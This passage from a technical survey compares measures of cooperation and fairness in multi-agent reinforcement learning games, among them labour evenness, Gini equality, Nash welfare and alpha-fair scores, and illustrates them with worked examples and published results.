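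The count also doesn't measure how clean the river was. In their version of the game, a new unit of waste appears with probability 0.5 at each step until the river is saturated. A group that holds waste at a steady level below saturation must therefore remove about one unit every two steps, whether it keeps the river spotless or leaves it fairly dirty, although apples grow faster when the river is spotless.

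*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* separates the amount of work from its division. Let L_i be the number of steps in which agent i does productive work, which in Cleanup means using the cleaning beam. The paper defines total labour, C, and evenness of labour, M, as

C = (L_1 + L_2 + … + L_N) / T

M = 1 − (sum over all i and j of |L_i − L_j|) / (2(N − 1) × sum of all L_i)

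M is the 2(N − 1) version of equality, computed from work instead of returns. It is 1 when all agents work equally and 0 when one agent does all the work.

Suppose each unit of waste in the orchard takes one step to clean. Group A's agents worked for 0, 2, 30 and 28 steps. The gaps between pairs add up to 116, or 232 when counted twice, and the denominator is 2 × 3 × 60 = 360, so M is 1 − 232/360 = 0.356. In Group B, with 15, 14, 15 and 14 steps, M is 1 − 8/348 = 0.977. Group C did no work, so its M is 0/0. The table includes a further ratio from the paper, total return divided by total labour:

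| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total labour (C) | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Evenness of labour (M) | 0.356 | 0.977 | undefined |
| Equality of returns, 2(N − 1) version | 0.367 | 0.981 | 1 |
| Return per unit of labour (U/C) | 1.33 | 1.21 | undefined |

Group A looks slightly more productive than Group B, but some of the apples were there at the start, before anyone had cleaned.

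M and E together don't show whether the agents that worked were rewarded, since neither depends on which agents worked and which ate. A measure of exploitation has to link each agent's work to its return. Mohamed and colleagues do this by reporting the share of the cleaning done by the two lowest earners. With four agents, an equal split would give 0.5, while Group B scores 0.52 and Group A 0.97.

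### Shared work and specialisation

The paper that introduced C and M tested them on two agents in a harder Cleanup, where the cleaning beam fails half the time. Its own method makes each agent value its partner's future rewards as well as its own, and also value equality between them. The averages over ten runs were:

| What agents learned to maximise | U | E | C | M | U/C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
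| Their own reward | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.67 |
| The average reward | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Own reward with inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| The paper's combined target | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 1.03 |

With two agents, E is twice the poorer agent's share of the return, and M is twice the lazier agent's share of the work. Under the combined target, the lazier agent therefore did 37 per cent of the cleaning on average, and the poorer one got about 39 per cent of the return.

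In the first two rows, one agent did all the cleaning, but the poorer agent's share of the return was 17 per cent when agents maximised their own reward and 3 per cent when they maximised the average. An agent trained on the average gets the same reward for an apple its partner eats as for one it eats itself, so a cleaner has little reason to go and eat. M is 0 in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

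Groups trained on the average reward worked almost as much as those with the combined target (0.28 compared with 0.30) but earned 42 per cent less. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* attributes this to the split between a cleaner and a free-rider. That may be right, but C counts every use of the cleaning beam, so a full-time cleaner that often fires at clean water would also have a low U/C. Counting the waste removed would help to distinguish these explanations.

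The unreliable beam probably favours shared work too, because it limits what a single cleaner can achieve. The paper also classed an agent as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times per 1,000-step episode. With the combined target, both agents qualified in nine of ten runs of the harder game but in only six of ten with a reliable beam. The standard is lenient, because if one agent cleans 50 times and the other 500, both count as cleaners even though M is only 0.18.

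C and M are most useful for showing what each part of the training target does. Agents did more work when they put more weight on their partner's reward. Both C and M rose until the weight became extreme, at which point M and equality fell sharply. A stronger preference for equality raised M and E but left C about the same, so it mainly changed who did the work.

A low M isn't necessarily a fault, since specialisation can be efficient. In OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues report an "effective number of cleaners" and note that it can fall either because agents free-ride or because they divide the labour. They tell the two apart by checking total cleaning and returns. Between the second and fifth trials, the Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B teams kept cleaning at a high level and their returns held or rose, which fits specialisation. Cleaning and returns both fell in GPT-6-Sol's team and three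 others, which fits free-riding. GLM-5.3-Flash's team is harder to classify, because its cleaning declined only slightly but its returns fell.

Specialisation can still leave the specialists very badly off. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego describes a Cleanup policy written by Gemini 3.1 Pro that assigns cleaning by identity number. The policy assigns more cleaners as pollution rises, always starting with the agents with the lowest numbers. The group earned 3.25 per step, but its worst-off agent finished with −182 because cleaning reduces an agent's reward by 1 in that version. If the agents had rotated the role, the same number could have cleaned at each step without the burden always falling on the same agents.

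Contribution counts can also be shown to players during the game. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), people and learning agents play Cleanup either seeing how much every player has recently contributed or seeing only their own contribution. Du and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind in which people cooperated when others could identify them but failed to when they were anonymous.

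### A different count for every game

Cleaning has no equivalent in most other games. For SocialJax, Guo and colleagues therefore chose a separate sign of cooperation for each type of game. Besides the counts for Harvest and Cleanup, they use:

| Game | What they count |
|---|---|
| Coins | Coins that agents collect in their own colour |
| Coop Mining | Gold, which agents can mine only together |
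| Mushrooms | Blue mushrooms, which reward everyone except the eater |
| Gift Refinement | Tokens that agents receive from others |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | "Cooperate" tokens that agents pick up |

More cooperative behaviour usually came with higher returns, but not always. The results for Cleanup were:

| What agents learned to maximise | River tiles cleaned | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Their own reward | 9 | 0 |
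| An altruistic target | 99 | 1,411 |
| A mix of their own and others' rewards | 107 | 1,780 |
| The group's reward | 110 | 970 |

The last two groups cleaned almost equally, but one earned 83 per cent more, probably because it harvested better. Guo and colleagues suggest that the gap arose because it is difficult to learn from a shared reward.

In Coop Mining, counting the gold mined would wrongly suggest that selfish groups cooperated more than groups that exchanged part of their rewards. The groups that exchanged rewards mined about a third less gold (204 compared with 298) but earned 66 per cent more. It is hard to see why, since gold is supposed to be the better-paid ore.

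The count for Coins includes only coins of the collector's own colour, so it omits the harmful behaviour, which is taking coins of the other agent's colour. Selfish agents collected 101 coins of their own colour, compared with 164 for agents trained on the group's reward, which makes them look about 60 per cent as cooperative. But their return was only 39, compared with 164. Each coin of the wrong colour lowers the total by 1, because the collector gains 1 and the other agent loses 2, so the selfish pair must have taken about 62 such coins. Measuring own-colour coins as a proportion of all coins collected would take these into account.

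In 2023, Du and colleagues found little agreement on how to measure cooperation, and described many measures as specific to one task or method. For example, papers on gifts counted gifts, and papers on punishment tracked how often agents fired. They called for a new set of measures that would apply across games.

The 2017 measures are now common for returns, but there is no standard measure of work. SocialJax, which shares three authors with the review, added more game-specific counts. In Cleanup alone, researchers have measured waste removed, steps spent cleaning, the effective number of cleaners and the share of the work done by the lowest earners. These can't be converted into one another without each agent's records.

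### Agents with different rewards

Differences in ability also complicate measures of work. Suppose one agent clears two units of waste per step and another clears one. If each cleans for 20 steps, M is 1 when calculated from time but 0.67 when calculated from waste removed. Choosing between these calculations requires deciding whether fairness means equal effort or equal output.

*Fairness over Equality* argues that methods such as inequity aversion treat a gap in rewards as a sign that some agent is behaving selfishly. This is reasonable when the agents are identical, but agents that differ can cooperate fully and still earn different amounts. A penalty on the gap then punishes them even though they cooperated.

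The paper illustrates this with two prisoners, the second of whom has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. The table gives their rewards in years, with the first prisoner's listed first:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| First defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

This is still a Prisoner's Dilemma for both, but no outcome gives them equal sentences, because the second prisoner's best result (five years) is worse than the first prisoner's worst (three years). If both cooperate, their sentences differ by five years. The most equal outcome in the table, with a gap of two years, occurs when the second prisoner defects and the first cooperates.

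Inequity aversion makes this betrayal more attractive. With a penalty of α for each year by which its sentence exceeds the other's, the second prisoner's adjusted reward is −6 − 5α if both cooperate and −5 − 2α if it defects. The penalty therefore raises its gain from defecting from 1 to 1 + 3α, which is 16 at the value of α = 5 that Hughes and colleagues used. If neither prisoner had an earlier conviction, α wouldn't make betraying a cooperator more tempting, because the two would serve equal sentences if both cooperated and the defector would serve the shorter one if it betrayed the other.

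The proposed remedy is to place each reward within that agent's own range:

rescaled reward = (reward − agent's lowest) / (agent's highest − agent's lowest)

The first prisoner's rewards run from −3 to 0 and the second's from −8 to −5. The table becomes:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 0.67, 0.67 | 0, 1 |
| First defects | 1, 0 | 0.33, 0.33 |

Mutual cooperation now counts as equal, and betrayal by either prisoner creates the largest possible gap.

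### Tests in Coins and Harvest

*Fairness over Equality* tests the idea in versions of Coins and Harvest with two types of agent. In one version of Coins, a low-reward agent gets 0.5 per coin and a high-reward agent gets 1.5. If the low-reward agent takes a coin in the high-reward agent's colour, the high-reward agent loses 3. In the reverse case, the low-reward agent loses 1.

A hypothetical episode shows how badly equality can mislead here. Suppose 100 coins of each colour appear and the agents collect all of them. If both cooperate, they earn 50 and 150, so E is 0.75 with the original formula. If the low-reward agent takes 20 of the other's coins, it earns 60. The other earns 120 from its remaining 80 coins but loses 60 in penalties, so it also ends with 60. E rises to its maximum of 1, while the total return falls from 200 to 120.

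Total return (U) can fail to show theft in this game as well. When the high-reward agent takes one of the other's coins, it gains 1.5 and the other loses 1, so U rises by 0.5, the same amount as if the low-reward agent had collected the coin itself. The paper avoids both problems by reporting returns and the proportion of own-colour coins separately for each type of agent.

Its modified versions of inequity aversion and social value orientation compare rescaled rewards, give some types of agent a heavier social penalty than others, and let agents rely on information from nearby agents instead of seeing everyone's rewards. The rescaling affects only the social penalty, so each agent still receives its ordinary reward from the game.

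The experiments used ten runs of 5 million steps for each method. In Coins with unequal rewards, ordinary learners took coins of both colours, and their average return fell to about zero. Standard inequity aversion produced some cooperation, but the high-reward agent in particular had trouble cooperating. With the modified version, both agents learned to collect only their own coins, and learned faster. Standard social value orientation barely improved on ordinary learning, but with its modified version, agents collected mostly their own coins.

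In Harvest with unequal rewards, standard inequity aversion made the low earners stop moving. With the modified version, both types kept harvesting, and they hit one another less.

The paper also tested agents with different abilities. In one version of Harvest, every apple is worth 1 but five of the ten agents have a wider time-out beam. Standard inequity aversion raised returns, peace and sustainability compared with ordinary learning but widened the gaps between the two types of agent. The modified form of inequity aversion closed those gaps.

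These results are better evidence for the three changes together than for rescaling alone, because the paper doesn't test each change separately. In the wide-beam game, the two types had similar reward ranges, so there was little difference for rescaling to correct. The weights are a more likely explanation, because the researchers set the social penalty's multiplier to 6 for agents with a wide beam and 4 for the others. They chose these weights by hand for each game and suggest that agents might learn them in future.

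### Choosing the range

In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff table gives each player's range of possible payoffs. In a grid game, nobody knows the best and worst that an agent could do, so the modified methods keep a running total of each agent's rewards, which gives older rewards less weight, and use the lowest and highest values it has reached so far. The average range settled quickly during training, so the comparison is stable, though not necessarily correct.

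Rescaling each agent's tally by its observed range can make a deprived agent look well off. Suppose one agent's tally has varied between 0 and 10 and is now 5. The other agents keep a second agent away from the apples, and its tally has never been higher than its current value of 1. The rescaled scores are 0.5 and 1, so the method would treat the excluded agent as being ahead.

Extreme events also distort the score, because the recorded range can only widen. In a game with fines, an agent whose tally once fell to −50 and has never exceeded 10 would score 0.83 at a tally of 0. Almost all its later tallies would fall in the top sixth of its range, so large differences in its success would barely change its score.

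Even when the ranges are known exactly, rescaling changes what the measure compares. In Harvest with unequal rewards, suppose each of the ten agents eats 20 apples. The low earners get 10 each and the high earners 30, so E is 0.75. If each agent's range is proportional to its reward per apple, rescaling raises E to 1, because E then measures how equal the harvests are instead of how equal the rewards are.

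Whether rescaling is an improvement depends on why the sentences differ. The two prisoners have the same rescaled score when one serves a year and the other serves six. Someone who thinks the earlier conviction justifies the extra five years can accept this. But if the extra years came from a biased judge, the rescaled score would hide that unfairness.

The paper compares its approach to progressive taxation, in which people who earn more contribute more. The comparison suits the heavier penalties for advantaged agents better than the rescaling. A progressive tax narrows the gap between incomes, whereas rescaling leaves the gap in place and excludes it from the measurement.

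### More than one reasonable outcome

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, argue that no single formula should decide what counts as success when the players' positions differ. Their simplest example is a game in which two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. They get nothing unless they choose the same one. Bach gives them 4 and 1, and Stravinsky gives each of them 2. They could also toss a coin that both can see:

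| Outcome | Average payoffs | Total | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4, 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Both follow a fair coin | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The total, the lowest payoff and the product are welfare functions, formulas that turn everyone's payoffs into one number for ranking outcomes. Each ranks a different row highest. All three are impartial, so the result doesn't depend on which player is labelled first.

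If the payoffs were instead 3 and 2 for Bach and 2 and 3 for Stravinsky, a fair coin flip would give each player 2.5 on average, and no impartial welfare function would rank another outcome above the coin flip. Stastny and colleagues note that the usual sequential social dilemmas similarly have one obvious form of cooperation. Researchers who study only such games can therefore overlook the choice they make when they pick a measure.

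Judging agents by their own ranges is close to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, another welfare function on Stastny and colleagues' list. This solution gives each player the same fraction of the most it could gain by reaching an agreement. In the concert game, it also selects the coin toss, which gives both players 75 per cent of their best payoff (3 out of 4 and 1.5 out of 2).

This approach isn't affected by the units of each player's payoffs, but it can be affected by options that nobody uses. Suppose the second prisoner could have got a sentence of only two years through a deal that neither prisoner ever takes. That prisoner's payoffs would then range from −8 to −2, and the rescaled score for mutual cooperation would fall from 0.67 to 0.33. Mutual cooperation would look unequal again, even though neither prisoner's sentence for it had changed.

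Stastny and colleagues score an outcome by several welfare functions and keep the best result. For each function w in a chosen set, they calculate

(w of the outcome − w of failed cooperation) / (highest possible w − w of failed cooperation)

and the score is the largest of these values. If the set contains the total and the lowest payoff, Bach scores 1 because it has the highest total, and Stravinsky scores 1 because it has the highest minimum. Choosing different concerts scores 0. The coin scores 0.9, or 1 if the set also includes the product.

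The rule still gives lower scores to outcomes that no reasonable standard supports. In a more extreme version of the game, one concert gives the players 15 and 10 and the other gives them 1 and 11. The second has a lower total, a lower minimum payoff and more inequality. When the set includes the total and the minimum payoff, the second concert scores 0.48 and the first scores 1.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. One game was a version of Coins in which one player benefits more from the coins that both must collect together. Pairs in which both agents maximised the total scored 0.82, and pairs in which both used a welfare function with a penalty for inequality scored 0.95. A mixed pair scored 0.12 with the roles assigned one way and 0.92 with them reversed. Two agents can therefore score badly together even when each pursues a defensible idea of cooperation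 and neither is selfish.

The rule is hard to apply because it requires the highest possible value of each welfare function, and nobody knows that value for most grid games. Adding a function to the set can also raise an outcome's score but never lower it, so almost any outcome would score well with a long enough list.

The rule is also not designed to choose between defensible outcomes. Suppose the three orchard groups are the only possible outcomes, failure means a return of zero for everyone, and the set contains the total return and the lowest return. Group A would score 1 because its total of 80 is the highest, and Group B would score 1 because its worst-off agent got 17 apples, the highest minimum. Group C would score 0.59. The rule would rank Group C last, but it would treat Group A, which left one of its cleaners with nothing, as equal to Group B, where every agent got apples.

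## Single scores that combine total and distribution

Separate measures can fail to rank two groups, which is a problem for a researcher who has to choose between two training methods. One group clearly beats another only if it does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. Group B has a higher total return than Group C but slightly lower equality (0.986 compared with 1), so neither clearly beats the other, even though every agent in Group B ate at least 17 apples and every agent in Group C ate 10.

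A direct comparison of the agents' returns settles that case. Group B *Pareto-dominates* Group C, meaning that at least one agent gets more and none gets less. But Group A doesn't dominate either group, and neither dominates it. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome dominates it. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, calls this a convincing minimum requirement but a very weak one, since giving everything to a single agent usually meets it. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, considers the weakness an advantage when setting goals for learning algorithms, because agents only have to avoid missing easy improvements. But Pareto dominance leaves too many pairs of methods undecided to be used for ranking them.

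Researchers therefore need either a single score or a rule for trading one measure off against another. For example, they could choose the most equal group among those whose totals are within 15 per cent of the highest, which here is Group B.

### Three tests for a score

Economists have long used three tests to judge welfare functions such as the total and the lowest return:

- *Improvement*: if one agent gets more and no agent gets less, the score should not fall.
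- *Transfer*: if a richer agent gives part of its return to a poorer one and remains at least as rich, the score should not fall.
- *Names*: if two agents swap returns, the score should not change.

Their usual names are the Pareto principle, the Pigou–Dalton principle and anonymity. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) states the transfer test in this lenient form. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use a strict form, in which a transfer to a poorer agent has to raise the score. (The inequality in their printed definition points the wrong way, so that taken literally the richer agent receives.)

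Total return passes the improvement test and the names test. A transfer leaves the total unchanged, so it passes the lenient transfer test and fails the strict one. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the plain sum as efficient and impartial but generally not equitable, which corresponds to failing the strict test. Endriss gives an example in which the sum ranks returns of 101 and 0 above returns of 50 and 50.

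Equality passes the names test and, as long as the total is positive, the strict transfer test. It fails the improvement test. If one agent in Group C found 10 more apples that nobody else could have reached, the returns would be 20, 10, 10 and 10, and E would fall from 1 to 0.85 even though no agent would be worse off.

### Lowest return and Nash welfare

The simplest score that responds to both total and distribution is the *lowest return*. It is 0 for Group A, 17 for Group B and 10 for Group C. It passes all three lenient tests, but it depends on only one agent's return. Group A would score 0 however much its other three agents ate, and Group C scores higher than a group with returns of 9, 50, 50 and 50.

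*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a refinement that breaks ties by comparing the second-lowest returns, then the third-lowest, and so on. This would rank Group A above a group in which nobody ate anything. It wouldn't raise the rank of the group with returns of 9, 50, 50 and 50, because the lowest returns already differ.

*Nash welfare* is the geometric mean of the returns:

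Nash welfare = (R_1 × R_2 × … × R_N)^(1/N)

Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the agents' returns, is 0 for Group A, 17.5 for Group B and 10 for Group C. It equals the average when all returns are equal. Otherwise it is lower, and it falls to zero if any agent gets nothing. Since the returns are multiplied, doubling one agent's return exactly makes up for halving another's. If every return is positive, Nash welfare passes all three tests in their strict forms. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) leaves out the root and uses the plain product. This gives the same ranking for groups of the same size, but Group B's score becomes 93,636, which is hard to interpret as a quantity of apples.

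Rescaling one agent's rewards in every group doesn't change how Nash welfare ranks the groups, an unusual property that helps when agents' rewards are in different units. Suppose the fourth agent in each orchard group gets 2 per apple instead of 1. Group A's total stays at 80, because its fourth agent ate nothing, while Group B's rises from 70 to 88 and overtakes Group A's. Nash welfare rises by 19 per cent in both Group B and Group C and stays at 0 in Group A, so the ranking stays the same. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) makes the same point about the price of anarchy, which compares the results of self-interested play with the best possible result. In its example, rescaling one player's payoffs changes the price of anarchy based on the sum but not the one based on Nash welfare.

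The sum, by contrast, has the advantage that its ranking of outcomes doesn't depend on where each agent's zero point is set, as Endriss explains. Giving one agent 10 extra apples in every outcome raises every total by 10 and leaves the ranking unchanged, but can change a ranking by Nash welfare or lowest return.

### Total times equality

Another approach is to multiply the plain total by equality. Group A scores 80 × 0.525 = 42, Group B scores 69 and Group C scores 40. Writing out the Gini coefficient shows what the product does:

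total × E = total − (sum over all i and j of |R_i − R_j|) / 2N

In Group A, the gaps add up to 304, so the score is 80 − 304/8 = 42. The score is the total minus a deduction for inequality. This form of the formula never divides by the total, so it avoids the extreme values that equality takes in games with fines. Returns of 30, 10, −20 and −10, for which E was −3.25, score 10 − 340/8 = −32.5.

The score is also a weighted sum of the agents' returns. With four agents, the weights from poorest to richest are 1.75, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25. Any gain raises the score because all the weights are positive, and any transfer from a richer agent to a poorer one raises it too because the poorer agent's return has a larger weight.

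If equality uses 2(N − 1) instead of 2N, the weights become 2, 1.33, 0.67 and 0, so the richest agent's return doesn't count. Group A's score falls to 29.3, and it would be the same if its first agent had eaten 400 apples instead of 40. Group C scores 40, so the choice between the two versions of the Gini coefficient determines which group scores higher.

#### The AI Economist

The best-known use of this product is in *The AI Economist* (2020), which simulates an economy where four agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. The most skilled agent gets 22.2 coins per house and the least skilled gets 11.3. A separate learner, the planner, sets income tax rates ten times per episode, and the revenue is returned to the agents in equal shares. The planner learns to maximise equality times productivity, where productivity is the agents' total coins.

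The paper used the 2(N − 1) version of equality, so coins earned by the richest agent raised the planner's score only if taxes moved them to someone poorer. Compared with an economy without taxes, the planner raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent, so the product of equality and productivity was about 31 per cent higher. Dividing all income equally brought equality close to 1, but the agents worked so little that the product was much lower.

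Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in a later paper also called *The AI Economist*, trained some planners to maximise this product and others to maximise an average of the agents' utilities. They call the average utilitarian, but it differs from total return because it weights each agent by the inverse of its pre-tax income, which favours low earners. With four agents, the planners scored 12 per cent higher on the product and 8 per cent higher on the average than tax rates based on a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that such a ranking depends on the chosen welfare function and on the assumption that people respond to taxes only in ways the simulation allows.

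#### How much inequality the product tolerates

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) ranks language models by how they hand out question-answering tasks to twelve smaller models. The score is equality in the number of tasks received multiplied by efficiency, which is the number of correct answers divided by their cost. The paper multiplies the two so that a model can't score well by completely sacrificing one for the other.

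| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient with the fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Recipients with the best record | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best of 20 models) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |

Equality would be 0.25 if three of the twelve recipients shared all the tasks equally and nine got none. The simple rule with this equality score still beat every language model, because its efficiency more than made up for its inequality. With the original Gini formula and twelve recipients, equality can't fall below 0.083, so even an allocator that gave everything to one recipient could win if it were efficient enough. Multiplying efficiency by equality rules out extreme inequality only if equality can reach zero.

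The published scores also differ from the products of the published averages, presumably because Shi and colleagues calculated a score for each of their 63 cases and then averaged those scores. Multiplying the averages would put Claude Sonnet 4 first among the models rather than fifth.

### Generalised Gini scores

Total times equality belongs to a larger family. A *generalised Gini score* sorts the returns from poorest to richest, written r_1 to r_N, and adds them up with falling weights:

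G = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + … + w_N r_N

Siddique and colleagues require the weights to be positive, strictly decreasing and sum to 1. Positive weights make the score pass the improvement test, sorting makes it pass the names test, and strictly decreasing weights make it pass the strict transfer test. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi also allow equal or zero weights, so their version includes the average return (equal weights) and the lowest return (all the weight on the poorest agent).

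With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, Group A scores 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 36 + 0.1 × 40 = 12.4. Group B scores 17.3 and Group C scores 10.

These evenly spaced weights add little new information, because for four agents the score always equals (total × E)/5 + total/20. Two groups with the same total and the same E therefore always tie. A group with returns of 57, 9, 7 and 7 scores 12.4, the same as Group A, even though, unlike in Group A, every agent eats. Weights that halve at each step (8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15) separate the two, giving 10.6 for the first group and 8.5 for Group A.

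The family works well for games that include fines, because the formula doesn't require positive returns. With the evenly spaced weights, returns of 30, 10, −20 and −10 score −6. Adding the same amount to every return raises every score by that amount, so rankings don't change. But someone has to choose a new set of N weights for each group size, and there is no obvious way to decide which weights for seven agents match 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for four.

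### One number for the trade-off

The *alpha-fair* family needs only one setting for any group size. Engineers use it to divide network capacity among users, and *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* applies it to agents in Cleanup and Harvest. It adds up a transformed version of each return:

sum over all i of R_i^(1−α) / (1 − α), or the sum of log R_i when α = 1

At α = 0, the score is the total return. At α = 1, it is the logarithm of the product of the returns, so it ranks groups exactly as Nash welfare does. As α grows towards infinity, the lowest return dominates the sum, and the ranking approaches a ranking by lowest return alone.

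The raw sums are hard to compare, so the table converts each into the return that would give the same score if all four agents received it:

| α | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average return) | 20 | 17.5 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 12.8 | 17.5 | 10 |
| 1 (Nash welfare) | 0 | 17.5 | 10 |
| Infinity (lowest return) | 0 | 17 | 10 |

Group A ranks first if α is below about 0.21, second if α is between about 0.21 and 0.63, and last if α is higher. Someone who prefers Group A to Group B is therefore committed to a very low α.

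By choosing α, a researcher sets how much total return the group should be willing to give up for its poorer members. A small gain for an agent with return R raises the score in proportion to 1/R^α. In Group A, the second agent has nine times as many apples as the third. At α = 0, an extra apple counts the same for either agent. The third agent's next apple counts three times as much as the second's at α = 0.5, nine times as much at α = 1, and 81 times as much at α = 2. So at α = 1, the score would rise even if the second agent lost several apples for the third to gain one.

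As with equality, researchers have to decide whether to score each episode and average the scores, or average each agent's returns across episodes and score those averages. For two agents that take turns getting 10 and 0, Nash welfare is 0 in every episode but 5 when calculated from their average returns. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* argues for scoring the average returns, on the grounds that optimising the average of the scores can't guarantee fairness. For the total, the lowest return, Nash welfare and generalised Gini scores, scoring the average returns never gives a lower result than averaging the episode scores.

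### Zero and negative returns

Nash welfare fails in many sequential social dilemmas because returns can be zero or negative. A single zero makes the whole score zero, so the score can't distinguish a group where one agent gets nothing from a group where four do. Negative returns are worse, because two of them multiply to a positive number, and an odd number of them can give a product with no real root. The alpha-fair formula also fails with negative returns, and when α is 1 or more, a zero return makes the score minus infinity.

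The usual repair is to add a constant to every return, take the geometric mean, and subtract the constant again. The result depends heavily on the constant:

| Constant added | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 8.3 | 17.5 | 10 |
| 6 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 18.6 | 17.5 | 10 |

Adding 1 to each return is common because programmers can do it by averaging log(1 + R). It raises Group A's score from 0 to 8.3, although one of its cleaners still has nothing. A constant slightly above 2 puts Group A ahead of Group C, and a constant of 100 puts it ahead of Group B. As the constant grows, the score approaches the plain average, so a large enough constant removes the extra weight on low returns that was the reason for using Nash welfare.

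The constant also makes the units matter again. If each apple is worth 0.1 instead of 1 and the constant is still 1, Group A scores 1.4 and Group C scores 1, which reverses their order.

Mohamed and colleagues use a repair of this kind:

exp(average of log(1 + [R_i + c]₊)) − 1

The brackets with a plus sign replace any negative value with 0. The shift c is 5 in Escape Room and 0 in their other games. The choice of 5 makes sense because an episode has at most five steps and each pull of the lever takes 1 from an agent's reward, so no agent can lose more than 5. But the formula subtracts only 1 at the end, so five agents that do nothing and earn nothing score 5. The score rises only to about 7.0 when the group earns the optimal total of 17 with the same three agents always at the lever. It would be 8.4 if the agents shared that total equally over many episodes. A reader who assumed that failure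 scores 0 would misjudge all three results.

In Cleanup and Harvest, where c is 0, returns of −1 and −1,000 have the same effect on the score. The added 1 also lets a group score above zero when one member earns nothing. Mohamed and colleagues' most productive Cleanup learners have a Nash welfare of 70 rather than 0, although their poorest agent earned nothing throughout training.

*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* adds a positive constant, ν, to each agent's expected return for the same reason. The constant reduces the extra weight that a given α puts on low returns. At α = 1, the third agent's next apple in Group A counts nine times as much as the second's without the constant, but only 42/10 = 4.2 times as much with ν = 6. A value of α is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives ν and the size of typical returns. When returns can be zero or negative, a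 generalised Gini score is safer because it needs no constant.

### One score or several

Some decisions, such as choosing training settings, require a single number. Mohamed and colleagues tried many settings and rated each by the average of a score across seeds minus its standard deviation. They made the selection twice, once with total return as the score and once with Nash welfare. Fixing a score in advance also guards against emphasising whichever of several measures favours the new method.

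*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) uses a single score that goes beyond returns. It objects to total resources as a measure because the total ignores free-riding and the elimination of agents, and doesn't distinguish cooperation from coercion. Its Stability Score is

max(0, a × productivity + b × survival − c × conflict)

where a, b and c are chosen weights. This brings in matters that no formula based on returns can cover, but the weights now decide how much conflict a gain in productivity excuses. Because the score can't go below zero, it also can't tell a society that narrowly failed from one that collapsed completely.

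A drawback of a single score is that very different groups can have the same one. Total times equality is 42 for Group A and also for four agents that each get 10.5. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* reports its measures separately for this reason. Borah likewise marks the best model on each measure in each game and names no overall winner. No formula for combining the measures is neutral, either, as the concert game showed.

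Like equality, any score that passes the names test and uses only returns would stay the same if Group A's cleaners and eaters swapped returns. In games like Cleanup, labour therefore has to be measured separately.

Using a single score to select a method is defensible if the researcher names the score beforehand and publishes its components. Zheng and colleagues come close to this by plotting equality and productivity next to their product. It would be better to publish each agent's return for every seed, which takes only four numbers per seed for a group of four. Anyone could then calculate all the scores above with their own weights, α and treatment of zeros.

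## How the choice of measure changes which method looks best

The table compares the three orchard groups on the four measures that Perolat and colleagues proposed and on four later ones:

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Group C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total return per step (U) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | A |
| Equality (E), 2N version | 0.525 | 0.986 | 1 | C |
| Sustainability (S), leaving out agents that never ate | 34.5 | about 50 | 11 | B |
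| Peace (P) | 4 | 3 | 4 | A and C |
| Lowest return | 0 | 17 | 10 | B |
| Nash welfare | 0 | 17.5 | 10 | B |
| Total times equality | 42 | 69 | 40 | B |
| Evenness of labour (M) | 0.356 | 0.977 | undefined | B |

Every group comes first on at least one measure. On the original four measures, Group B looks weakest, since it comes first on only one and has the only imperfect peace score. With the other four included, it comes first on five of the eight. Neither count means much, because lowest return, Nash welfare and total times equality all fall when some agents get very little, so someone could make Group B look best by listing all three.

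These groups were invented to disagree. Whether the measures also disagree about real training methods is a question for experiments.

### Ten methods in three games

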